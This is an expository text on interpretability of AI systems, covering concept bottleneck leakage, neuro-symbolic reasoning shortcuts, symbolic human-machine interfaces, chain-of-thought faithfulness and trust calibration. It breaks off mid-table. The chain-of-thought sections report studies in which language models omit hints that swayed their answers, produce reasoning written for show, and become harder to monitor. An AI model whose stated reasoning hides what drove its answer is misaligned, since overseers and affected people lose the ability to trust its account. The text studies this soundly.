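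Translating activations into text is proving easier than full explanation, and Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its working systems, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if some of its alarms are false, because people can investigate each one before acting. But if a bank gave an applicant a translated activation as the reason for a refusal, that translation would have to be correct, and the bank currently has no dependable way to check.

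## Neural networks that decide through named concepts

Researchers who study a trained network have to find its features before they can name them. Designers can instead choose named concepts before training and build a network that uses them to make its decisions, as Rudin suggests for images. The two main ways to do this differ in how the system gets from concepts to a decision.

### Concept bottleneck models

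A *concept bottleneck model* predicts a list of named concepts and then predicts the answer from that list. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Researchers often test it on photographs of 200 bird species labeled with properties such as "black wings" and "medium-sized".

The model first uses a neural network to turn the photograph into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. A score of 0.9 for "black wings" means an estimated 90 per cent chance that the bird has them. A second network, often just a set of weighted sums, then uses only these scores, not the photograph, to calculate a probability for each species.

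To train both parts, developers need the correct concepts and the correct species for every photograph. They often train the parts together by minimising

species error + λ · concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

A user can read the concept scores next to the answer and change any that are wrong. If a brown bird in deep shadow gets 0.8 for "black wings", the user can set the score to 0, and the second network will recalculate the species. Researchers call this an *intervention*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that people can also use interventions to give hints. A radiologist who notices bone spurs on an X-ray can enter that concept directly, which would be very hard to do by editing pixels.

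If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, a neural network can satisfy the first two premises of the argument for symbols, because its concepts have familiar names and each decision can be traced in terms of those concepts.

### Rules in place of the second network

A *neuro-symbolic predictor* also starts with a network that predicts concepts, but it passes them to logical rules. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the design with a car that has to decide whether to stop. The network examines an image from the dashboard camera and estimates the chance that it contains a pedestrian or a red light. A person has written the rule:

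*Stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Otherwise go.*

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and the system treats the two as independent. The car may go only if both are absent, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. More generally, a common type of predictor finds the probability of an answer by adding the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts that lead to it under the rules.

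If the network assigns a probability of 1 to a red light, the probability of "go" is exactly zero. An ordinary concept bottleneck model doesn't guarantee this, because its second network learns how to use the concepts. Some neuro-symbolic designs don't guarantee it either, because they apply the rules only during training, as a penalty.

Developers usually train neuro-symbolic predictors without concept labels, which are expensive to collect. They label each image only with the correct action, and training adjusts the network until the rules produce that action. No label marks which images contain a red light, so the network's "red light" output is connected to red lights only by the part that output plays in the rule.

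### Leakage

Even a concept that developers have trained with labels can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens using only one concept, "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so that fact alone would leave the model guessing. But the network that scores the concept could learn to give crows 0.90 and ravens 0.98. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, and the network that predicts the species can separate the birds by checking whether the score is above 0.94. A user would read "black wings: yes" as the reason for "raven", when the difference in scores might really come from the shape of the beak.

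This is *leakage*, in which a concept's score carries information that isn't about the concept. It can also make interventions go wrong. When a user marks a concept as present, the usual procedure sets its score to a high value from the training data. If that value is 0.98, a user who only confirms that a crow has black wings will change the model's prediction from crow to raven.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that a concept's score can carry information beyond the concept because of how these models are trained. Training rewards a score from which the concept can be recovered, but doesn't penalise any other information the score contains. In the worst case, a single concept's score could encode the entire image.

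They tested this on two sets of pictures in which the model had to name an object's shape using concepts that carry little information about shape. Ordinary concept bottleneck models were right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, so they must have been using information other than the named concepts. In one of the sets, the concept values also removed 20.6 per cent of the uncertainty about the picture's orientation, which is unrelated to shape.

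The remedy adds a third term to the training objective, which pulls each concept's internal value towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. All birds with black wings then get nearly the same value for that concept, so the value carries little information that could separate crows from ravens. The table compares ordinary models with models trained using the strictest version of this remedy. Leakage here is the share of uncertainty about certain unlisted properties that the concept values removed, beyond what the true concepts already removed.

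| Pictures | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strict | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object shapes (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Object shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the object shapes, the remedy removed all the leakage that the test could detect, and accuracy fell sharply to about the level the concepts could support. It was less effective on photographs, and on CIFAR-10 it barely reduced leakage. Even low measured leakage doesn't guarantee that a model uses only the named concepts. With the weakest version of the penalty, leakage on Shapes3D fell to 2.5 per cent, yet the model still classified every shape correctly, so it was still relying on information outside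 those concepts.

The strict models still predicted the concepts about as well as the ordinary ones, and they responded better to interventions. In some tests on photographs, correcting several concepts increased an ordinary model's error. Another remedy rounds each score to yes or no before the second network receives it. Two models built this way also scored only 24 and 30 per cent on the two sets of shapes.

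### Is some leakage acceptable?

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers are wrong to try to eliminate leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labels cost money and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If a model for recognising reptiles is confined to a list that lacks "scales", it will do badly, and people are unlikely to use it.

Espinosa Zarlenga showed that preventing leakage can reduce accuracy, using the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model designed not to leak identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A leaky model with 500 extra unnamed activations identified 73.3 per cent and predicted the 22 concepts almost equally well.

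A model with so many unnamed activations could learn to ignore the named concepts, and then interventions would do nothing. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for any error in predicting the species when every listed concept is set to its true value. With this penalty, interventions improved the leaky model's accuracy, and the model gave the most weight to much the same concepts as the strict model. For a given species, the two models shared on average 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, compared with 4.45 for two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, the leaky and strict models shared 2.01.

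Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The first is that the unnamed part of the model supplies what the concepts leave out:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here *I* measures shared information. Once the concepts *C* are known, the unnamed part *R* should add as much information about the species *Y* as the whole image *X* does. The second condition is that each concept's contribution to the answer stays in the part of the model that an intervention changes.

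The defence is convincing about accuracy but less so about explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But a strict model reaches its answer from the 22 scores alone, so those scores fully explain it, even when it is wrong. For at least a quarter of the birds, the leaky model was right and the strict one wrong, and the extra information presumably came from activations that nobody can name. We can't tell from similar large weights what 500 smaller ones do together.

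A later paper, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, also weakens the case for interventions. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, prove that correcting a concept can increase a model's error by any amount, even if the second condition holds exactly and the first very nearly holds. They then tested the effect of correcting only some of the concepts, as people usually would in practice.

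One experiment used bird models with 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty did slightly better, on average, once all 50 concepts were correct. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that made things worse reduced this to 51.4 per cent. The increases in error were mostly small, and accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent, but a person who corrects a concept reasonably expects the answer to improve.

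An accurate correction can make the prediction worse because the second network learns from the first network's typical mistakes. Suppose the first network usually gets both the wings and the beak of a jay wrong. The second network can learn that this pair of mistakes means "jay". If a user corrects the wings but not the beak, the second network receives a combination that may never have appeared in training.

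Whether leakage is acceptable depends on what people use the concept names for. A birdwatcher who mainly wants the right species should probably choose the leaky model, but a bank that gives concepts as its reasons for refusing a loan should not. If a network's "stable job" score also carried information about where applicants lived, the bank would cite the job in its refusal letter without disclosing that the address had also affected the decision.

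### Reasoning shortcuts

With leakage, a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. A neuro-symbolic predictor can even give the right answer while using the wrong concept, which Marconato and colleagues call a *reasoning shortcut*.

Suppose the car's network classifies every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops for pedestrians, because the rule is to stop for either. On a street with a pedestrian and no traffic lights, the printed trace would be "red light: yes; therefore stop". Training can't correct the misclassification, because it penalises only wrong actions and stopping is the right action.

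The mistake becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle. The new rules allow the vehicle to pass a red light in an emergency but still require it to stop for pedestrians. If a pedestrian steps into the road and the network reports a red light instead, the vehicle drives on, even though the new rules are correct and the vehicle has followed them.

Formal checks can fail for the same reason. Engineers might prove that the vehicle always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is present, but the proof would not protect a pedestrian whom the network labels as a red light.

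Collecting more images doesn't solve the problem. With two concepts there are four situations, and the car must stop in three of them: a pedestrian, a red light, or both. In each of these, the network could report any of the three without changing the car's action. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to report the situations, of which only one is right. Even a million examples of every situation would be consistent with all 27. In general, if *M* combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, there are *M*ᴹ ways to report them.

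### Sixty ways to read four digits

A standard exercise for these systems uses pairs of images of handwritten digits. A network reads each image separately, a rule adds the two digits, and the only training label for each pair is the correct sum. Suppose there are just two training examples. Images of a 4 and a 5 are labelled 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 are labelled 5.

If the network reads all images of the same digit in the same way, it can get the first sum in ten ways, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, and the second in six, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0. So 10 × 6 = 60 readings of the four digits fit the training data perfectly, and only one is right.

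One of the wrong readings swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. It gives 5 + 4 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5, so both training sums are correct. But given a 4 and a 2, the network reads a 5 and a 3, and the system adds these correctly to get 8 instead of 6.

Extra information rules out some of the wrong readings:

| Addition to the training | Readings left | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | nothing |
| The network must be able to redraw each image from its reading | 36 | another network to train |
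| Whether the first digit is larger | 15 | a second answer for every pair |
| The product of the digits | 4 | a second answer for every pair |
| Both the product and which digit is larger | 1 | two more answers for every pair |
| The sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 | two well-chosen examples |
| Labels for one 4 and one 3 | 1 | a person to label them |

Redrawing helps because a network that reads two different digits as the same number can't redraw both, but it doesn't prevent swaps. Training on the product as well as the sum still leaves four readings, because multiplication, like addition, gives the same result in either order. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly write that it leaves only the correct reading.

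Marra and colleagues describe a version with even less to learn from. The system receives only three images and the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by classifying every image as 0.

### When shortcuts can be ruled out

Whether a task allows shortcuts depends partly on its rules. Let *g* be the true concepts in an image, α(*g*) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A way of reporting concepts fits the training data if

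β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the data

If accurate reporting is the only way to meet this condition, the task has no shortcuts of this kind. For common probabilistic predictors, this also rules out shortcuts that mix several readings. The guarantee applies to a network that fits the training data perfectly, and it assumes that the image determines the true concepts and that those concepts determine the answer.

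In the simplest safe case, each answer can come from only one combination of concepts. If *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1, the rule 2*A* + *B* gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so a network that always gets the answer right must have the concepts right too. The rule "*A* or *B*" gives the same answer for three of them, so a network can get the answer right with the wrong concepts, as in the car example.

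Addition can also be safe from shortcuts, although many pairs of digits have the same sum. It is safe if the same network reads each image separately and the training data include every digit paired with itself, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on all have different sums, and each sum fixes the reading of one digit. This doesn't work for a rule that only tests whether two binary digits differ, because a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will always give the right answer. Reading the images separately still cuts the number of shortcuts in that task from 15 to 1.

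Developers can check for shortcuts before training a model. Marconato and colleagues describe a program, countrss, that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows, and a method by Takemura and colleagues that checks whether any exist.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. This is expensive, and in the worst case people would have to label every possible combination. A large pretrained model could supply the labels instead, but such models make mistakes even with basic concepts.

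Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, need far fewer labels. Their network turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions. The average position of the labelled examples of a concept becomes its *prototype*, and the closer a new image is to a prototype, the more likely the network considers that concept. If an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 3 and a squared distance of 3 from the prototype for 8, and there are no other options, the probability that it is a 3 is

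e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88

With one labelled example per concept, the system's F1 score for recognising concepts, which reflects both missed and false detections, rose from 4 to 96 per cent on one digit task. The method's theory assumes that images of different concepts form separate clusters, which is more plausible for digits than for street scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report better concepts on real driving images, but Marconato and colleagues report that neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels removed every shortcut there.

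Changing the rules can take less work. If engineers add a rule that a red light and a green light never appear together, the network can no longer report a pedestrian as a red light when the traffic light is green. This works only if the training images include pedestrians at green lights, and somebody has to work out which rule is missing. It can't help with the digits, because the rules of addition are fixed.

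Developers can try to reveal any shortcuts that remain. A method called bears trains five to ten networks and encourages them to learn different interpretations of the concepts. One network might report pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse, but they would agree about green lights. Users can tell from the disagreement not to rely on the pedestrian and red-light concepts, and developers can tell which concepts to label first. The method requires training several networks instead of one, and it doesn't remove the shortcuts.

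A shortcut does no harm if people only need the right answer and conditions stay the same as in training, but it matters when they reuse the concepts or rely on the explanation. The car's trace, like those of other neuro-symbolic systems, accurately records the reasoning over symbols but doesn't show how the network produced "red light". To find out whether the car stopped for a traffic light or a pedestrian, someone has to check the network's concepts against images in which people have already labelled both.

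## Symbols and words as the interface between people and machines

Making a network decide through named concepts can reduce accuracy and usually takes many labelled examples. A machine could instead decide in whatever way works best and use symbols only to communicate with people. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue for this in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. They leave open whether machines need symbols for their own reasoning, but think machines should explain their decisions, and take advice, in symbols that their users already understand.

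They reach this view by considering two alternatives. People could learn to read the machine's internal representations, which they call a poor way for us to design our own future. Or people and machines could exchange raw data, such as images, videos and recordings of movement. Exchanging raw data suits skills that are hard to put into words, but it burdens people too much in tasks that also depend on explicit knowledge.

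Suppose a hospital wants its delivery robot to keep off wet floors. If the manager can only compare recordings of the robot's routes, they have to watch many pairs, choose the better one each time and hope that the robot learns why. With symbols, the manager can tell it in words not to drive on wet floors. The same problem arises when the robot has to explain its behaviour to people, because viewers can see from a video of a detour where the robot went but have to guess why.

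Kambhampati and colleagues want symbols to supplement these other channels. In one of their systems, a person helps a learning agent by marking which parts of an image matter. Drawing the regions by hand is tedious, so the person names the relevant objects and an object detector finds their pixels.

On this view, people still need familiar names, but the decision itself need not be symbolic, so neural networks are allowed. The explanation is then no longer automatically faithful, as it is in a rule system, because the symbols the user reads are not the steps the machine carried out.

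### Three problems for a symbolic interface

An explanation in the user's words can usually only approximate a decision made in other terms. The hospital robot might slow down because of a particular mixture of speed, load and reflections from the floor, and "the floor is wet" would describe only part of that mixture. The user's advice to the robot has to be approximate too. A robot told to keep away from the wards at night still has to work out how far away to stay and from what time.

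Somebody also has to assemble the vocabulary, which can come from users, developers or documents about the task. Kambhampati and colleagues warn against taking it from the machine, since symbols that a robot learns for its own planning, as the robot Anathema Device did, may make no sense to people. To ground the words, the system needs a way to recognise when each one applies, typically a classifier trained on examples, and it should apply them as the user would. For everyday words, labels from online workers are good enough because people mostly agree. In a specialist field, the experts may have to supply the examples. Some classifications will be wrong, so the interface has to allow for uncertainty.

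The vocabulary a system shares with its users will nearly always lack some words. The system can sometimes detect a missing word because nothing it can express accounts for its decision. It could then highlight the part of the scene that mattered and ask the user for a word. A missing word is harder to detect when people teach by demonstration. If a robot has the words "wet" and "crowded" but not "waxed", and a manager steers it around a waxed floor that happens to be crowded, the robot may wrongly learn to avoid crowds. A machine that is much better than people at a task might rely on concepts that no human language has a word for, and would have to teach them to its users.

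### Answering "why not my plan?"

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a system of this kind. It answers people who would have acted differently from the agent. Its answers use preconditions, like those in a planner's action descriptions, and costs, both expressed in the user's concepts.

One of their examples is a modified version of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent has to get past a skull to reach a key. The agent plans to jump over the skull, and its plan has a total cost of 20. A player asks why it doesn't walk left instead. The system tries the player's suggestion in the agent's internal model of the game, which may be a neural network or a simulator, and finds that the move fails.

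To find out why moving left failed, the system lists the player's concepts that were absent at that moment. Suppose these are "no skull on the left", "holding the key" and "on a ladder". The system then samples similar situations in which moving left works. In one of them the agent isn't holding the key, so holding the key can't be a precondition. In another the agent isn't on a ladder, so that can't be one either. The remaining concept is "no skull on the left", and the system tells the player that moving left requires it. If it had ruled out every concept, it would have concluded that the player's vocabulary was incomplete.

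The player then asks why the agent doesn't attack the skull, an option the researchers added to the game. This plan works but costs more. The system looks for a concept that guarantees a high cost:

minimum cost of *attack* when *skull on the left* is true = 500

This is the lowest cost found in any sampled situation where the concept applies, so other circumstances could raise the cost but not lower it. Since 500 is more than 20, this minimum is enough to explain why the agent's plan is better. For longer plans, the system adds up the minimum costs of the steps until the total exceeds the cost of the agent's plan.

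Because the classifiers make mistakes, the system gives each possible explanation a probability. It found the right precondition or cost in every test, but in one *Montezuma* case it gave the right precondition a probability of only 0.51. The concept was present in most situations, so finding it wherever the action worked was weak evidence that the action required it.

These explanations are post-hoc, but they come from running the agent's own model, so they are more like the clerk's figure of 31,250 than the bank's misleading letter. They show why the player's plan is worse according to that model, but not how the agent found its own plan. If the model wrongly treats a harmless skull as deadly, the explanation will repeat the error.

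Sreedharan and colleagues tested the explanations on 100 graduate students. Of the 20 students who compared an explanation that named a precondition with a shorter one that only identified the failed action, 19 found the first more useful. For costs, 16 out of 20 preferred an explanation that named concepts to a list of each step's cost. Students rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at 3.47 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.21 for costs.

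Other students played a version of *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. This version had a hidden rule that the player must turn on a switch first. Whenever students broke the rule, they saw an explanation and had to start again.

| Explanation | Players | Average time | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition, in words | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
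| Saliency map that included the switch | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The result supports the claim that raw images burden people, although the puzzle suited the verbal explanation unusually well. The words nearly revealed the hidden rule, while the map showed the switch but not what to do with it. The study also didn't test whether people would notice a wrong explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from users' own concepts can easily reinforce their confirmation bias.

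### Symbols as descriptions of thought

People may also use symbols largely as an interface. In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) propose that symbols are primarily tools for communication. For example, one person can learn from another that a berry is poisonous without eating it. They hypothesize that thinking itself consists of sub-symbolic patterns of neural activity, which symbols describe. In their view, people also use symbols privately to guide and justify their own thinking.

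In brain scans, the word "house" produces nearly the same activity as the Portuguese word "casa", so most of that activity seems to represent houses rather than the word itself. Researchers can detect the length of a written word in brain activity 100 to 150 milliseconds after it appears, but this information is gone by 300 milliseconds. The word's meaning builds up gradually until about 400 milliseconds and then persists.

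These findings suggest that the brain represents a word separately from what it stands for. But they come mostly from studies of people reading words and don't show which representation people reason with. Silver and Mitchell offer their answer as a conjecture and allow that people may use both. Most people can imagine the taste of peanut butter on a peach without being able to describe it. But to multiply 1,539 by 20, they have to work with the digits, because nobody has an intuitive sense of such large quantities.

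Symbols can also improve sub-symbolic learning. Silver and a colleague trained neural networks to do arithmetic with images of handwritten digits. Networks that also had to identify each digit as they read it did better than networks that only gave the result. They did better still when the code for each number reflected its size, with 5 written as a row containing five ones.

Silver and Mitchell's hypothesis weakens the second premise of the argument for symbols, that a symbolic decision leaves a trace in familiar terms. The premise is true of MYCIN because its rules are the steps of its reasoning. But if symbols mostly describe thinking that happens in another form, a clear account of a decision may be only a description of it, and may be wrong. Silver and Mitchell cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that the reasons people give for their actions are often not what caused them.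 For example, a loan officer who writes "unstable employment" on a form may have decided on a hunch. The premise therefore applies only to systems that use symbols to make their decisions.

Their hypothesis also allows for words that both describe a thought and help produce it. In a language model, researchers can investigate how much the words contribute by changing the text, cutting it short or comparing it with the activations.

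### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. This looks like the interface Kambhampati and colleagues wanted, with a vocabulary that nobody has to assemble. Many researchers treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought regarded them as a way to make models interpretable. The figure was 16 of 42 among papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems.

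To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers commonly ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

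Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and was not consistently higher for larger ones.

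Young also scored the same cases with a second method. It searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes", then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table leaves out the sixth kind of hint, which reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
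|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor hint, probably because they measure different things. The phrase search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A chain of thought could mention the professor but reach the professor's answer by a different argument. Scores also vary between studies, so no single percentage measures how faithful a model is. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young thinks more explicit hints, a different version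 of the model and a looser judging standard may all have contributed.

A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. This is a problem for an applicant whose bank uses a language model, because they would probably see only the answer.

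Unfaithful reasoning can also occur without planted hints, for example when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length are more faithful on ordinary questions, but still not entirely so. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, where the model leaves something out rather than giving a false account.

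### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for chains of thought that continue after the model has in effect settled on an answer. They tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from part of the reasoning in three ways: training a small network to read the answer from the activations, interrupting the model and making it answer at once, and having another model read the text so far and judge whether it indicated an answer.

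On fairly easy questions that mostly tested recall, the activations and the interrupted answers revealed the final choice long before the text did. Much of the written reasoning on these questions was for show. On difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1's activations and text moved towards the answer at almost the same rate, so the written steps seemed to contribute to the answer. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern less clearly, with a noticeable gap between activations and text even on the hard questions. Stopping the models as soon as the activations indicated a confident answer cut the text by up to 80 per cent on the easy questions and 30 per cent on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

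### The case against reading it as thought

Kambhampati argued for a symbolic interface in 2021, but he does not think chains of thought provide one. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), he, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that people should not treat a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. Developers usually reward a model for correct answers and ignore the text that comes before them, so training does little to make that text a valid argument.

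Kambhampati and colleagues trained small language models on mazes, their solutions and the search steps of A\*, a standard route-finding program. These steps record which squares A\* has examined and which it still has to examine. The researchers trained other models with steps from different mazes. These models found correct paths about as often as the models trained with the right steps. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed right and swapped steps. The researchers suggest that the models benefit from a consistent pattern, regardless of its meaning.

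The length of a model's written working is also a poor guide to how hard the problem is. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long working for a space with no walls, which A\* would have solved with almost no search.

These experiments show that a model can benefit from text whose content is irrelevant to the problem. It is less clear how far the results apply to large models trained on ordinary language, whose words already have meanings. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may make sense as reasoning, but say this may be accidental and users can't rely on it.

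They are especially sceptical of the "aha" moments that DeepSeek's researchers admired in R1. They argue that a person who says "aha" may have had a sudden insight, but when a model writes it, the only change is that its text is one token longer. Boppana and colleagues' results count against this, because sudden realisations and changes of direction appeared almost exclusively in responses where the activations showed a large shift between possible answers. Their results on timing were inconsistent, so it is less clear whether the words and the shift coincide. An "aha" therefore seems to be a sign that the model's answer was unsettled, but not a reliable marker of when it changed.

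Readability can also conflict with performance. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, DeepSeek retrained it on carefully chosen English examples, and its answers became less accurate. Kambhampati and colleagues would rather let models use whatever intermediate text works best, even if nobody can read it. This is consistent with the 2021 position, which called for a separate interface built for people. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) adds that relying on chains of thought for monitoring in safety-critical areas seems unwise without better evidence that they match the model's internal computation.

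### When the task needs the words

The research organisation METR thinks such conclusions go too far. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model does not need to write down a hint like "the answer is A", because it can use the hint immediately. But if a task is too hard to do without writing, the important steps have to appear somewhere in the text.

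METR tested this by giving models maths problems they consistently got wrong, along with clues that gave away the answers. Some of the 131 clues were quite hard to work out. One gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056. To find out which clues needed written reasoning, the researchers asked the models to solve them without any.

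METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. The chain of thought plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them. METR also had another model read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and judge whether the first model had used a clue. It detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the easiest clues, even though the reasoning often didn't acknowledge them.

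The standard here is looser than Chen and colleagues'. A chain of thought could pass if it worked through the clue correctly, even if it falsely attributed the numbers to a dream. When METR required the text to disclose the use of the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because they otherwise often ignored them. Still, the result is strong evidence that developers can catch complicated misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, provided that the misbehaviour requires the model to reason in writing.

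A loan applicant gets less from a model's chain of thought. The influences that most need exposing may be simple ones, such as a postcode or a foreign-sounding name, which can affect the model's decision without any written reasoning. The chain of thought could set out a long and correct calculation of the applicant's debts but omit the postcode that changed the decision.

Models also need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks than before. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their basic ability to predict text improves. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

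For some tasks, developers can make the written steps produce the answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it to get the answer. A bank could have a model turn its lending policy into code and then use the code to decide each application. As with MYCIN's explanations, the record of the code's steps would be faithful because those steps produced the decision. A lending expert could check the translation once, before the bank used it. But this works only for questions that the model can put into symbols, which excludes much open-ended reasoning.

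## Whether explanations lead people to rely on AI correctly

The fourth premise of the argument for symbols is that being able to check a decision makes trust in it warranted. This implies that people who see the reasons for advice will follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. According to *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), researchers hoped that people would be less likely to follow an AI's prediction if the explanation suggested flawed reasoning, but experiments have generally not confirmed that explanations improve reliance in this way.

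### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A loan officer who accepts a credit score is vulnerable because the borrower might default. *Reliance*, by contrast, is behaviour. People tend to rely on machines they trust, but an operator may trust a machine without having time to switch it on, and a loan officer may follow a score they distrust because the bank requires it.

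Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that people trust a system to do something in particular, which the paper calls a *contract*. The loan officer might trust a program to predict defaults but not to treat applicants of different races alike. A system is *trustworthy* for a contract if it can fulfil that contract, whether or not anyone believes it can.

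Trust is well *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

If a program is right about 70 per cent of loans, an officer who gives every prediction exactly that much trust is well calibrated overall but can't tell which predictions to reject. Lee and See use the word *resolution* for how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An explanation could improve resolution. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit model that does no better than a coin toss overall, but is right more often for some groups of people than for others. An explanation that revealed this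 pattern would help the officer decide when to rely on the model, even though the model's accuracy would be unchanged.

Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. For example, a company with a large budget may produce both an accurate model and an attractive screen. If the officer trusts the model because of the screen, the trust is unwarranted even though the model deserves it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) would still count such trust as appropriate if it matches what the system can do. But the officer's trust would remain if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust is to measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The more their trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

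### A hundred loans

Suppose a bank tests its program on 100 old loans whose outcomes it knows. The program predicts whether each borrower repaid, and is right about 70 of them. A clerk who doesn't know the outcomes sees each prediction and gives a final answer. The bank tries this without explanations and with each of two kinds of explanation.

| What the clerk sees | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | All advice followed | Correct answers |
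|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 56 | 12 | 68 | 74 |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 63 | 19 | 82 | 74 |
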